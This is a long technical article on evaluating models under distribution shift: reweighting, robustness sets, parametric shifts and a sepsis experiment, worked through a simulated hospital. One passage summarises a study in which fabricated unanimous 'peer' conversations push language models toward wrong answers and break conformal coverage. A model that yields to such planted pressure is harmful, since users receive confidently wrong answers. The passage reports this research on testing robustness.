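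Tasche's paper on joint shift examines weights that are the product of a function of the inputs and a function of the outcome, a form other researchers had proposed. This form covers both covariate shift and label shift. In the two-variable hospital, it also covers any policy that multiplies the odds of a test by the same factor for the sick and the healthy. Tasche shows that when there are two classes and the inputs are informative about them, the new input distribution and the new prevalence together determine the weights. But testing 90% of both the sick and the healthy removes the link between disease and testing, which no weights of this form can do. Product weights fitted to a testing rate of 90% and a prevalence of 50% give an estimated accuracy of 57.3% for the crude rule, which is much closer to the true accuracy than 73.1% but still too high.

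### When testing depends only on recorded age

Now suppose doctors at a different hospital order tests by age and ignore signs of illness. Half of the patients are older and half are younger, and 70% of the older patients and 30% of the younger ones are sick. Doctors used to test 90% of older patients and 10% of younger ones, and they now test 90% of both groups. Age and the test order are both inputs, but the crude rule uses only the order.

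The weight is the new testing rate for a patient's age group divided by the old one (or the same ratio for not testing). It depends on age and the order but not on disease, so the criterion holds and this is a covariate shift:

| | Old count | Weight | Reweighted count | Crude rule is right for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, tested | 4,500 | 1 | 4,500 | 70% |
| Older, untested | 500 | 1 | 500 | 30% |
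| Younger, tested | 500 | 9 | 4,500 | 30% |
| Younger, untested | 4,500 | 0.11 | 500 | 70% |

Before the change, the rule is correct for 66% of patients. The reweighted records give an estimated accuracy of 50%, which matches the true accuracy under the new policy. In both hospitals, the rule is no better than chance after a move to 90% testing, but input reweighting can predict this only in this hospital.

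### Missing at random and missing not at random

Statisticians who study missing data make the same distinction as the one between these hospitals. *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation* (Shannon, Liu and Reluga, 2026) gives the standard definitions. Values are missing completely at random if every case has the same chance of a gap. They are missing at random if that chance depends only on recorded values. Otherwise they are missing not at random.

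Suppose someone wants to estimate the results that untested patients would have had. In the hospital that tests by age, results are missing at random, so tested and untested patients of the same age would have similar results. Shannon and colleagues prove that filling in such gaps is a covariate shift problem, provided that every relevant kind of patient had some chance of being tested and some chance of not being tested. The missing value is the outcome, and the rest of the record is the input. Patients with a result form the old distribution, and patients without one form the new distribution. Weights based on the recorded values then correct for the difference between the two groups.

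Other papers also connect covariate shift with missingness at random. *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* (2026) notes that under missingness at random, complete and incomplete cases may differ in their inputs but have the same distribution of the outcome given those inputs. *Machine Learning for the Production of Official Statistics* (2025), which studies biased transaction data in Japanese labour statistics, treats covariate shift and missingness at random as equivalent.

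In the running example, test results are missing not at random when the model's inputs don't include the diagnosis. In the simulation by Thams and colleagues, sick patients have an average test result of 0.5 and healthy patients an average of −0.5. Most tested patients are sick, so the average among them is 0.23. The untested patients would have averaged −0.23 if doctors had tested them. If the record includes neither age nor the sign, tested patients differ in the record only by their results, and the evaluator has no basis for the weights.

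But the old records also contain the final diagnosis. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the tested and the untested would have had similar results, so the results are missing at random once the evaluator accounts for the diagnosis. Joint weights work for the same reason. The evaluator can use the outcome to explain who got a test, while the model must predict before anyone knows the outcome.

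### Shared support and effective sample size

Even when the criterion holds, reweighting the old data may be impossible. Every combination of values that can occur under Q must also have occurred under P. This requirement is called shared support, although Q need not cover everything in P. Suppose doctors tested everyone over 65 and nobody younger, then lowered the threshold to 50. This is a covariate shift, but the old records contain no tested 55-year-olds, so calculating a weight for such a patient would require dividing by zero. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who wants to know how a model will perform in intensive care but has data only from an emergency department. Some events happen only in intensive care, and reweighting the emergency records cannot produce them. The shifts that Thams and colleagues study avoid this problem because they never move a testing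 probability all the way to 0 or 1.

Reweighting works in theory when a combination was merely rare in the old data, but it causes trouble in practice. In the hospital that tests by age, younger patients with a test made up 5% of the old records, and each now counts nine times. A sample of 200 old records would contain about ten such patients, who would carry 45% of the total weight. If two or three of them were unusual, the estimate would be badly off.

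Kish's effective sample size is the usual measure of this cost:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size equals the number of cases when all the weights are equal, and is smaller otherwise. It comes from survey sampling, as *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) explains. For the hospital that tests by age, 10,000 old records have an effective sample size of about 2,195.

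This figure is only a guide to the uncertainty, because it ignores how the weights relate to the quantity of interest. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) compares the variance of the results under three shifts, each with an effective sample size of seven sixteenths of the actual sample size. The variance matched Kish's approximation under one shift. It was 12% higher than the approximation when the large weights fell on cases with high scores, and 27% lower when they fell on cases with low scores.

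The effective sample size also doesn't indicate whether the weights are correct. In the running example, the misleading input weights of 1.8 and 0.2 give an effective sample size of 6,098, while the correct joint weights give 4,795. For the hospital that tests every second patient, the input weights are all equal, so they give the full 10,000 but correct nothing.

A common way to limit the variance is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* explains that a power of 0 makes no correction, a power of 1 corrects fully, and smaller powers are more stable but leave more bias. In the hospital that tests by age, taking the square root reduces the weight of 9 to 3 and increases the effective sample size from 2,195 to 6,400. But with the weights rescaled to average 1, the estimated accuracy is 60%, while the true accuracy is 50%. The paper proposes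 averaging over models fitted with different powers, because the best power depends on features of the problem that nobody knows in advance.

When people use weights to train a model, the extra variance can add more error than the correction removes. *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* (2025) predicts students' test scores in one population from data on another. The true mathematics scores were available in both populations, so the predictions could be checked directly, and none of the weighted models was as accurate as the unweighted one. The weights worked best when they used only the inputs that were most informative about the scores. Some other inputs separated the two populations well but had little to do with the scores, so weighting on them added variance and did little to improve the predictions. Shannon and colleagues had more success using weights to fill in missing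 data, but in their simulations weighting reduced the typical error (root mean squared error) by only 3% on average, even though they capped extreme weights and raised them to a power.

### The answer depends on what counts as an input

A change can be a covariate shift for one set of inputs and not for another. If the hospital that tests by age stops recording age, the test order is the only input left. The share of sick people among tested patients then falls from 66% to 50% when the policy changes, so P(Y|X) changes too. Weights based on the order alone are again 1.8 and 0.2, and the reweighted estimate of the crude rule's accuracy under the new policy is still 66%.

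In the paper on class prior estimation, Tasche calls covariate shift "fragile" for this reason and proves when it remains covariate shift after some inputs are dropped. The remaining inputs must predict the outcome as well as the full set did in the old data. In this hospital, age alone meets that condition, because the test order adds nothing to the prediction once we know a patient's age. The test order alone does not meet it. Label shift, by contrast, remains label shift whichever inputs are dropped.

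A change in how often values are missing can have the same effect. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) studies data in which only this rate changes. The problem reduces to covariate shift if the data mark which values are missing, but not otherwise, even if values go missing completely at random.

Suppose half of all patients smoke, and a disease affects 40% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers. If staff record every smoker, patients with no record of smoking have a 10% risk. If staff record only half of the smokers, a third of the patients with no record smoke, and the group's risk is 20%. Zhou and colleagues prove that after such a change, the best linear model for the old data can do arbitrarily worse on the new data than always predicting the average. Marking missing entries solves the problem here because staff forget at random. It would not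 be enough if staff asked about smoking only when a patient looked ill, because the mark would then carry information about disease, as a test order does in the running example.

A recent case from work on language models shows how much can depend on the choice of inputs. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the correct one with a chosen probability, often 90%. The evaluator takes questions with known answers and records the probability the model gives each correct answer. The evaluator then sets a threshold that 90% of these probabilities reach and, for each new question, includes every answer whose probability reaches it. The guarantee assumes that the new cases behave like the old ones.

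Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, set the threshold while each model was answering alone. They then showed the models the same kind of questions along with an invented conversation in which all the "peers" gave the same wrong answer. Across four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems, the prediction sets contained the correct answer only 73.9% of the time. With a separate threshold for each model, coverage fell to 61% for Qwen2.5-7B but stayed at 90% for Gemma-2-9B. A larger version of Qwen2.5, with 32 billion parameters, did little better, at 63%.

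The weighted form of conformal prediction for covariate shift makes no difference here. The input is the question, and the distribution of questions has not changed, so every weight is 1. Hu and Su add that knowing in advance which questions an attacker will target would not help. The weight depends only on the question, so it would have to be the same whether or not the question comes with a hostile conversation.

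If the conversation is instead counted as part of the input, the attack becomes a covariate shift. The correct answer to a question is the same whatever the peers say, so its distribution given the question and the conversation does not change. Weighting would then work in principle, if the evaluator knew how common each conversation is in use compared with the calibration data. Adding the test order to the inputs does not turn the hospital's shift into a covariate shift, because the rest of the record does not determine whether a patient is sick.

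But the attacker writes the conversation, and can write a different one after seeing any estimate the defender makes. Hu and Su therefore argue that there is no fixed distribution from which to calculate the weights. The calibration data also lack support for the new inputs, since the models answered alone and there are no hostile conversations to reweight. Setting a new threshold on answers given under pressure restored coverage to 90%, but this requires the defender to know which conversations are hostile, and the average prediction set for the four models combined grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four possible answers.

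## How can a model be tested against the worst change in one conditional distribution?

The joint weights in the previous section give the right answer if the evaluator knows how often the hospital will test the sick and the healthy, but nobody knows this before the model goes into use. The evaluator can instead choose a set of distributions the model might be used on, called the robustness set, search it for the one on which the model performs worst, and report the performance there. This requires only one collection of cases with known outcomes, with no retraining and no data from a second hospital.

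The set needs a limit, because a population consisting entirely of a model's mistakes would give any imperfect model an accuracy of zero. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, set the limit through the size s of a subpopulation. A distribution Q belongs to the set if the evaluation distribution is a mixture

P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′, with a ≥ s,

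where Q′ describes everyone else. No kind of case can then become more than 1/s times as common as it was. With s = 1 nothing can change, and with s = 1/2 the share of any kind of case can at most double. The worst-case subpopulation is the one with the highest average loss.

### Joint, marginal and conditional sets

The widest robustness set allows any change in the joint distribution of X and Y. To find the worst case, the evaluator averages the loss over the share s of cases where it is highest. With the 0/1 loss, the worst-case error rate is e/s, where e is the model's overall error rate, or 100% if s is smaller than e. The crude rule in the running example is wrong about 26.9% of patients, so its accuracy is 1 − 0.269/0.5 = 46.2% on the worst half and zero on the worst quarter. Any other model with the same error rate would get the same figures, whatever kind of mistakes it made.

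Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, object that a joint set also fails to separate errors due to poor predictions from errors due to noise in the outcomes. In their example, 85% of the points lie to the right of zero and have very noisy outcomes, while the 15% to the left have no noise. A line fitted to all the points mostly follows the right-hand group and has a higher average loss on the left. But the worst cases in the joint set are mostly right-hand points whose outcomes happened to fall far from the line.

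Their alternative is a marginal set, in which only P(X) can change. The evaluator first averages the loss over all cases with the same inputs, which removes the noise, and then looks for the subpopulation with the highest average:

sup over Q of E_Q[ E_P[ℓ(Y, f(X)) | X] ].

The result is never worse than the result for a change in the joint distribution. Duchi and colleagues developed the method for training models, and Li and colleagues use it to evaluate a fixed model. The evaluator can also restrict the change to a few characteristics, such as age and race.

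Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness to Dataset Shift*, the preprint of their 2021 paper, proposed a conditional set, in which only P(W|Z) can change. For a change in testing policy, this is the distribution of test orders given disease and any recorded characteristics that influence doctors' decisions. The three sets give these results for the crude rule:

| Robustness set | What can change | Accuracy, worst half | Accuracy, worst quarter |
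|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | P(O,Y) | 46.2% | 0% |
| Marginal | P(O) | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Conditional | P(O\|Y) | 46.2% | 0% |

The joint and conditional results agree only because the rule makes mistakes equally often on the sick and the healthy. Suppose doctors had tested 60% of the sick and 5% of the healthy. Out of 10,000 patients, the rule would then miss 2,000 sick people and wrongly flag 250 healthy ones. The worst quarter in the joint set would include all 2,250 mistakes, for an accuracy of 10%, and at least 80% of its patients would be sick. The conditional set keeps the share of sick patients at one half, so its worst quarter would contain 1,250 sick patients, all misclassified, and 1,250 healthy ones, 250 of them misclassified. Its accuracy would be 40%.

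### What a marginal audit misses, and what it adds

In the running example, a marginal audit over test orders gives an accuracy of 73.1% at every size, because reweighting the inputs cannot change the crude rule's accuracy. The set of marginal shifts therefore does not include the switch to testing every second patient, which lowers the accuracy to 50%.

The omission also affects what Li and colleagues call a certificate of robustness, the smallest subpopulation size at which the worst-case loss is still acceptable. If the hospital requires 70% accuracy, the marginal audit certifies the crude rule for subpopulations of any size. The conditional audit certifies it only for sizes of at least about 0.9, because the worst-case error rate at 0.9 is 0.269/0.9, or about 30%.

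Duchi and colleagues recognise that assuming a fixed P(Y|X) may be too optimistic. They expect the assumption to hold when people label data by looking at the inputs, as when annotators describe a picture. It may fail when something unrecorded affects the outcome. For example, when a model predicts reoffending, people charged with the same crime may differ in income or neighbourhood, and these differences may vary between racial groups. The paper therefore also derives upper bounds on the loss that allow for unmeasured causes, though the bounds become looser as the effect of those causes grows.

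A marginal set can also be too broad. If the inputs include age, the set contains populations much older or younger than the hospital's, even when the evaluator only wants to know about changes in test ordering. Subbaswamy and colleagues show this with a real diagnostic model, at a subpopulation size of 0.6. The age distribution of the worst-case population differed substantially from the original when the distribution of the features could change freely, but stayed close to it when only test ordering could change. A low score when all the features can change might therefore mean that the model does badly on certain age groups, which is worth knowing but is little help in judging how changes in test ordering affect the model.

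If the evaluator adds the outcome to the variables that can change and leaves Z empty, the set includes changes in P(Y|X). But the share of sick patients can then change too, as in the example with 80% sick patients. The evaluator needs to put the outcome in Z to study a new policy on the same population.

If the population itself might change, a marginal set is the right choice. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The model's average error varies much more across groups defined by both age and race than across groups defined by either one alone. To cover every racial group of patients aged 50 or over, they suggest a subpopulation size of 5%, the share of the smallest such group in the data. The evaluator doesn't need to name the groups in advance, because the search covers every subpopulation of that size defined by age and race.

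### The selection function and the fixed population

The conditional method begins with the average loss for each combination of W and Z,

μ(W,Z) = E_P[ℓ(Y, f(X)) | W,Z].

A selection function h(W,Z), with values between 0 and 1, gives the share of each kind of case that enters the subpopulation. The worst-case loss is

R_s = sup over h of (1/s) E_P[h(W,Z) μ(W,Z)], subject to E_P[h(W,Z) | Z=z] = s for every z.

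Unlike a marginal audit, this test requires the evaluator to select the same share s of patients at every value of Z, so the distribution of Z in the subpopulation is the same as in the full data. The weight on each selected case is h/s, which is the new P(W|Z) divided by the old one.

In the two-variable hospital, Z = Y and W = O. With s = 1/2, the evaluator must select 2,500 of the 5,000 sick patients and 2,500 of the 5,000 healthy ones. The worst choice starts with every patient the rule gets wrong and fills the remaining places with patients it gets right:

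| | All patients | Is the rule right? | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, tested | 3,655 | Yes | 1,155 |
| Sick, untested | 1,345 | No | 1,345 |
| Healthy, tested | 1,345 | No | 1,345 |
| Healthy, untested | 3,655 | Yes | 1,155 |

The rule is right about 2,310 of the 5,000 selected patients, or 46.2%. The selection matches a policy of testing 46.2% of the sick and 53.8% of the healthy, which doctors would be unlikely to adopt on purpose. At sizes below 0.269, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. Thams and colleagues therefore object that a plausible size is hard to choose.

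Testing every second patient is within the set for s = 1/2, because the largest increase in testing rate, for healthy patients, is from 26.9% to 50%, which is less than double. The true accuracy under that policy is 50%, a little above the worst case. Testing 90% of everyone is outside the set, because it multiplies the testing rate for healthy patients by 3.35. To include it, the evaluator would have to lower s to 0.299. The worst-case accuracy would then be 10%, although the rule's actual accuracy under the 90% policy is 50%. The worst-case accuracy is therefore a safe lower limit for every policy in the set, but the actual accuracy under a given policy can be much higher.

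### The dual formula

With many variables, nobody could search all the possible selection functions one by one. Subbaswamy and colleagues turn the search into a simpler problem by introducing a Lagrange multiplier η(z) for the constraint at each value of Z. The multiplier acts as a threshold: the worst-case subpopulation includes cases whose expected loss is above η(Z) and leaves out those below it. The worst-case loss becomes

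R_s = E_P[ η(Z) + (1/s)(μ(W,Z) − η(Z))₊ ],

where (x)₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The threshold η(Z) is the conditional quantile of the expected loss that leaves a share s of the cases above it. At s = 0.2, for example, it is the 80th percentile among cases with the same Z. If Z is empty, η is a single number and the formula is the one for a marginal set, which finance uses under the name "conditional value at risk" to measure the average loss in the worst share of outcomes.

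Among sick patients in the running example, the expected loss is 1 for the 26.9% without a test and 0 for the rest. With s = 1/2, the threshold is the median, which is 0, and the formula gives 0.269/0.5 = 0.538. The same calculation applies to healthy patients, so the overall error rate is 53.8%, as in the table.

### Estimating the worst case from data

In real records, the evaluator sees one loss per patient, not μ, the average loss for patients of that kind. The evaluator therefore has to estimate μ and η first, usually with machine learning when the variables are continuous or numerous. Putting these estimates directly into the dual formula can produce a large bias, because estimates from flexible methods improve slowly as data are added and smooth out the differences they are used to find.

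Subbaswamy and colleagues use cross-fitting to keep the data that select the subpopulation separate from the data that score it. The evaluator divides the records into K parts, sets one aside, and uses the others to estimate μ and then η. The evaluator then applies these estimates to the part set aside, marking a patient as selected (ĥ = 1) if the estimated loss is above the threshold. After doing this for every part, the evaluator averages over all N patients:

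R̂_s = (1/N) Σ [ η̂ᵢ + (1/s)(μ̂ᵢ − η̂ᵢ)₊ + (1/s) ĥᵢ(ℓᵢ − μ̂ᵢ) ].

The last term is the "debiasing" correction. It replaces the estimated loss of each selected patient with the loss that actually occurred. Since (μ̂ᵢ − η̂ᵢ)₊ equals ĥᵢ(μ̂ᵢ − η̂ᵢ), the estimated losses cancel and the formula simplifies to

R̂_s = (1/N) Σ [ η̂ᵢ + (1/s) ĥᵢ(ℓᵢ − η̂ᵢ) ].

The estimate of μ now matters only for choosing who is in the subpopulation. A small error in μ̂ can select the wrong patients, but only ones whose expected loss is close to the threshold, so the average changes very little. A small error in η̂ also has little effect, because it raises the first term and lowers the second by the same amount, provided that the selection includes a share s of the patients at each value of Z.

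Li and colleagues, who propose a different debiased estimator for marginal sets, dispute that this one is debiased. They argue that the proof wrongly treats the threshold as a separate quantity to estimate and applies Danskin's theorem, which concerns optimisation problems, to a formula that contains no optimisation. Their criticism of the proof may be fair, but debiasing requires that small errors in μ̂ and η̂ cancel, and this cancellation does not depend on the theorem.

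The guarantee has several conditions. The loss must not take extreme values too often, and the estimates of μ and η must converge to the truth, with their largest errors shrinking faster than N^(−1/3). This is slower than the usual N^(−1/2), so it leaves room for many machine learning methods. The expected loss must also vary smoothly around the threshold. Under these conditions, R̂_s approaches the true worst-case loss at the usual rate and has an approximately normal distribution. A 95% confidence interval is

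R̂_s ± 1.96 σ̂/√N,

where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the terms in the sum. For the crude rule with 10,000 records, the interval around the worst-half accuracy of 46.2% is about 1.7 percentage points either way, twice as wide as for ordinary accuracy. The intervals generally get wider as s falls.

The smoothness condition fails for a yes-or-no variable such as a test order. Among sick patients in the running example, the expected loss is either 0 or 1. All 3,655 tested patients are at the threshold, but the subpopulation has room for only 1,155 of them. Subbaswamy and colleagues break such ties by adding a random number between 0 and ε to each expected loss. They prove that this changes the worst-case loss by at most ε, which they set to 0.00001 in their experiment.

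### The sepsis experiment

Subbaswamy and colleagues tested how well models for diagnosing sepsis would perform if test ordering changed, meaning a shift in P(test order | disease, age, sex). The data from Hospital A covered 278,947 emergency encounters over four years, and 2.1% of the patients had sepsis. They held out 10,000 patients for the evaluation and trained the models on the rest. The inputs were age, sex, summaries of vital signs and of two blood tests (lactate and white cell count), and markers for missing tests.

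The researchers first calculated the highest possible rate of lactate testing for each subpopulation size. Doctors at Hospital A ordered the test for 11% of patients. If a subpopulation half the size of the original included all of these patients, they would make up 22% of it. After consulting medical experts, the researchers decided that doctors would order the test for at most 50% of patients, which corresponded to a subpopulation 0.21 times the original size in the 2020 preprint. The performance of the ordinary model, a random forest (a combination of many decision trees), fell below the chosen safety threshold at sizes under 0.35. By the same arithmetic, a size of 0.35 corresponds to a maximum ordering rate of roughly 31%.

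Data from 96,574 encounters at Hospital B then provided a check on the worst-case accuracy predicted from Hospital A's data alone. Hospital B's ordering rate was 23% for lactate and almost the same as Hospital A's for the white cell count. The age distributions were very similar, and 39% of Hospital B's patients were women, compared with 42% at Hospital A. The subpopulation size that matches Hospital B's ordering rate is 0.39 in the published version of the paper and 0.47 in the preprint. In the preprint, the ordinary model's accuracy at Hospital B was nearly equal to the predicted worst-case accuracy.

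This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because a worst-case figure is meant to be a lower limit and the prediction would also have succeeded if the model had done much better. If ordering were the only difference, such a close match would be surprising, since Hospital B would need to have almost the most harmful policy in the set. Other differences may also have lowered the accuracy. Sepsis was more common at Hospital B, at 2.8%, and this alone would lower accuracy by up to 0.7 percentage points for a model that misses most cases.

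Hospital B's policy could also lie outside the set even though the overall ordering rates match, if it tested some groups of patients much more often than Hospital A did. The comparison covers only two hospitals, and they belong to the same network, so they may share equipment, guidelines and record systems. A hospital elsewhere could measure lactate or record sepsis differently, and the method assumes that these practices stay the same.

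The choice of Z is also questionable. It includes disease, age and sex but no vital signs, and doctors may well order a lactate test because a patient has a fever or a racing pulse. If they do, selecting more tested patients also selects more patients with a fever, which is the same problem that arises when age is left out of Z. Adding vital signs would not be simple, because Z should contain only things that come before the test is ordered, and the dataset summarises vital signs over a period that can extend past that point.

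### A model built to ignore the testing policy

The experiment also included a model designed for this kind of shift. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, call their method the "surgery estimator", because it cuts the changeable part out of the calculation. If we leave out age, the probability that a tested patient with result L is sick is proportional to

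P(Y) P(O=1|Y) P(L|Y,O=1).

The middle factor is the testing policy. The surgery estimator removes it and predicts from P(Y) P(L|Y,O=1), as if the hospital had assigned tests without regard to who was sick. For the mildly reassuring result discussed earlier, it gives a risk of 33% under any policy. That is correct when the hospital tests 90% of everyone, but under the old policy the correct risk was 58%.

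Deleting the changeable variable would not always achieve this. In the paper's example, a model diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Smoking, which the data do not record, causes cancer and leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, and aspirin relieves chest pain. If prescribing habits vary, the link between chest pain and cancer varies with them, so a model that drops aspirin is still unstable. The surgery estimator keeps both variables but removes the part of the calculation that depends on prescribing. The developer needs a causal diagram that shows which mechanisms may change. When some causes are unrecorded, the training data may not be enough to calculate the result.

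Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the surgery estimator gives the best prediction among those that do not depend on the changeable mechanisms. Under further conditions, it also has the lowest worst-case squared error of any predictor when those mechanisms can change without limit. The drawback is lower accuracy when little has changed. In the two-variable hospital, which has no test results, the surgery estimator would give every patient a 50% risk and do no better than a coin toss, while the crude rule is right 73.1% of the time under the old policy. In the paper's simulations, ordinary regression was more accurate near the training conditions, but its error grew quickly as conditions moved away from them. On real bicycle rental data, where the task was to predict one season from the other three, the surgery estimator had the lowest error of four methods in three of eight tests. In one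 of the other five, its mean squared error was 54.8, compared with 47.7 for ordinary regression.

For the sepsis experiment, the researchers approximated surgery by weighting each training case by 1/P(o|y,d), where o is the order, y is disease and d is age and sex. In the running example, tested sick patients get a weight of 1.37 and untested ones 3.72. All four groups then have the same total weight, and the order no longer predicts disease. The resulting sepsis model had higher worst-case accuracy than the ordinary one for almost every size of shift, and its worst-case accuracy stayed above the safety threshold throughout the range that the experts considered plausible. However, the evaluation shifted P(O|Y,D), the same distribution that the weights had neutralised. The method therefore worked as designed, but we don't know from this test how well it would work if doctors also responded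 to vital signs.

Subbaswamy and colleagues also calculated the qSOFA score for these patients. Doctors work out this score at the bedside from breathing rate, blood pressure and level of consciousness, without laboratory tests. If test ordering depends only on disease, age and sex, as the researchers assumed, a new ordering policy doesn't change the distribution of qSOFA scores among the sick or the healthy, so the score's accuracy stays the same. This makes qSOFA a useful baseline for a model that relies on test orders, whose advantage over a simple score may disappear when ordering changes.

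### What accuracy hides

Accuracy is a poor measure for a disease that affects 2.1% of patients. A model that never predicts sepsis is 97.9% accurate, and the preprint used this figure as its safety threshold. Only about 210 of the 10,000 evaluation patients had sepsis, so a difference of 0.1 percentage points in accuracy is ten patients, equivalent to nearly 5% of the sepsis cases. Accuracy also treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. A model that found half of the sepsis cases but raised 200 false alarms would be about 97% accurate and count as unsafe, although doctors might reasonably prefer it to no warning.

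The threshold causes another problem when Subbaswamy and colleagues repeat the audit with a marginal set, in which test orders, demographics and disease can all change together. Both models fell below the threshold after even minor shifts, and their worst-case accuracies were nearly identical. The researchers conclude that an evaluator who used only this set would wrongly reject the robust model for a hospital where only test ordering changes. This conclusion holds, but the marginal result is less alarming than it sounds, because the share of patients with sepsis can rise in this set, which also lowers the accuracy of the model that never predicts sepsis. At a size of 0.8, that model's worst-case accuracy is 97.4%, which is below the threshold it defines.

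*A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024), a later study by some of the same researchers, measured performance by AUROC instead of accuracy. It used 60,998 encounters from five hospitals in one network to test a model that predicts whether hospital patients will deteriorate. The AUROC was 0.986 overall and 0.919 on the worst 5% of the data. A second step searched the worst 10% for recognisable groups and found 13, including 562 patients with both anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease, for whom the AUROC was 0.81. Adding training data from that group closed much of the gap.

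The robustness set in that study is marginal. It consists of 91 characteristics such as illnesses, age and the circumstances of admission, so it covers changes in who the patients are, not in how doctors test them. The method also doesn't exactly fit the AUROC, which compares pairs of patients rather than averaging individual losses. The researchers therefore selected the subset with the highest expected loss and then calculated its AUROC, but another subset of the same size could have a lower one.

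## How can the search be limited to plausible changes?

Thams and colleagues object that in their simulated hospital, any worst-case subpopulation smaller than about 27% of patients, including a sensible-sounding one fifth, leads to a policy no doctor would follow, with tests for all of the healthy and none of the sick. The evaluator can set only the subpopulation's size. At one half, the testing rate can lie anywhere from 46.2% to 100% for the sick and from 0% to 53.8% for the healthy. A larger subpopulation narrows both ranges, but the evaluator cannot specify that the two rates would probably rise or fall together.

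### Adding a shift to the log-odds

Thams and colleagues instead describe the change in policy with a formula that has a few adjustable numbers. They write the old testing rate as

P(O=1|Z) = σ(η(Z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here η(Z) is the log-odds of a test for patients with characteristics Z, and σ turns log-odds back into a probability. In the running example, η is 1 for the sick and −1 for the healthy, which gives the rates of 73.1% and 26.9%. The new policy adds a shift function s to the log-odds:

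P_δ(O=1|Z) = σ(η(Z) + s(Z;δ)).

The list of numbers δ controls the shift, and δ = 0 leaves the policy unchanged. With s = δ, everyone's odds of a test change by the same factor, e^δ. With s = δ₀(1 − Y) + δ₁Y, the healthy and the sick have separate shifts, and an evaluator can add terms for age in the same way. A parametric robustness set contains every distribution the formula produces while δ stays within chosen limits.

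The log-odds scale makes changes to rare and common events easier to compare. Adding ten percentage points to a probability of 60% is a modest change, but adding them to a probability of 1 in 10,000 makes the event a thousand times more common. Few doctors think in log-odds, but when the shift is the same for everybody, each δ corresponds to exactly one overall testing rate. A doctor can therefore suggest a fall in that rate from 20% to 15%, and the evaluator can look up the δ that produces it.

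For a yes-or-no variable such as a test order, η can be any function of Z. A continuous variable must follow a distribution from the exponential family, which includes the normal, Poisson and gamma distributions. The evaluator can also shift several distributions at once, such as those of the testing policy and patient age.

### Reweighting for a given shift

Once the evaluator has chosen δ, the joint weight for each old record follows from the formula:

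w_δ(O,Z) = exp(s(Z;δ)·O) × (1 + exp(η(Z))) / (1 + exp(η(Z) + s(Z;δ))).

This is the new probability of the doctor's decision divided by the old one. The importance-sampling estimate of the loss is the weighted average over the n old records,

(1/n) Σ ŵ_δ(Oᵢ,Zᵢ) ℓᵢ,

where ŵ_δ is the weight with an estimate of η in place of the true function. The evaluator needs only the recorded losses and not the model itself.

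Suppose the log-odds of testing a healthy patient rise by 0.5, while nothing changes for the sick. The testing rate for the healthy then rises from 26.9% to 37.8%. To reflect this change, each healthy patient with a test gets a weight of 1.40, each healthy patient without one gets 0.85, and each sick patient gets 1. Out of 10,000 patients, the crude rule now wrongly flags 1,888 healthy people, up from 1,345, so its error rate rises from 26.89% to 32.32%.

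Finding the worst δ is difficult because the weighted average can have several peaks as δ varies, and finding the highest one is NP-hard in general. The search may also end at a value of δ that produces very large weights, which make the estimate unreliable.

### Covariances in place of weights

Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the loss near the old policy by a quadratic function:

E_δ[ℓ] ≈ E[ℓ] + δᵀg + ½ δᵀHδ.

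The gradient g gives the slope of the loss at δ = 0, and the matrix H gives its curvature. Both come from the old data without any weights. For a test order and the simple shift s = δ, they are

g = E[cov(ℓ, O | Z)]

H = E[cov(ℓ, (O − p(Z))² | Z)], where p(Z) = P(O=1|Z).

To derive the first formula, differentiate P_δ(O|Z) with respect to δ, which at δ = 0 gives P(O|Z) multiplied by O − p(Z). The derivative of the expected loss is therefore the average of ℓ × (O − p(Z)), which is the conditional covariance of the loss and the test order. If the model does worse on tested patients than on untested patients with the same Z, this covariance is positive, and more testing raises the loss. To estimate it, the evaluator fits one model to predict the loss from Z and another to predict the order from Z, then multiplies the two prediction errors for each patient and averages the products.

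In the running example, the crude rule is wrong about a healthy patient exactly when a doctor has ordered a test, so ℓ = O for the healthy. The covariance among them is 0.269 × 0.731 = 0.197. Half of all patients are healthy, so the slope is 0.0983. The curvature is half of 0.269 × 0.731 × (1 − 2 × 0.269), or 0.0454. For a shift of 0.5, the approximation gives

0.5 × 0.0983 + ½ × 0.5² × 0.0454 = 0.0548.

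The predicted rise in the error rate is 5.48 points, compared with an exact rise of 5.43.

A straight-line approximation would sometimes miss the harm. If the log-odds of being tested rise by the same amount for everyone, the crude rule's gains on the sick offset its losses on the healthy, and the slope of the error rate is zero. But the curvature is positive, so any uniform change in testing makes the rule worse. A uniform rise of 0.5 raises the error rate from 26.9% to 28.0%, and the quadratic approximation also gives 28.0%.

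The approximation gets worse as the curvature changes along the way from the old policy to the new one. For a shift s = δ in a single variable, Thams and colleagues prove that the error is at most

½ × sup over t in [0,1] of ‖C(tδ) − C(0)‖ × ‖δ‖²,

where C(tδ) is the covariance of the loss with the squared deviation of the order, calculated after a fraction t of the shift, and ‖C‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of a matrix C. The same argument applied to the shift of 0.5 for healthy patients gives a limit of 0.21 points, about four times the actual error of 0.05. A large shift can go badly wrong. For the hospital that starts to test 90% of everyone, the approximation gives the crude rule an error rate of 73%, although the true figure is 50%. The bound is also hard to use as a warning, because it depends on covariances under policies that the hospital has not yet tried.

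### Finding the worst shift

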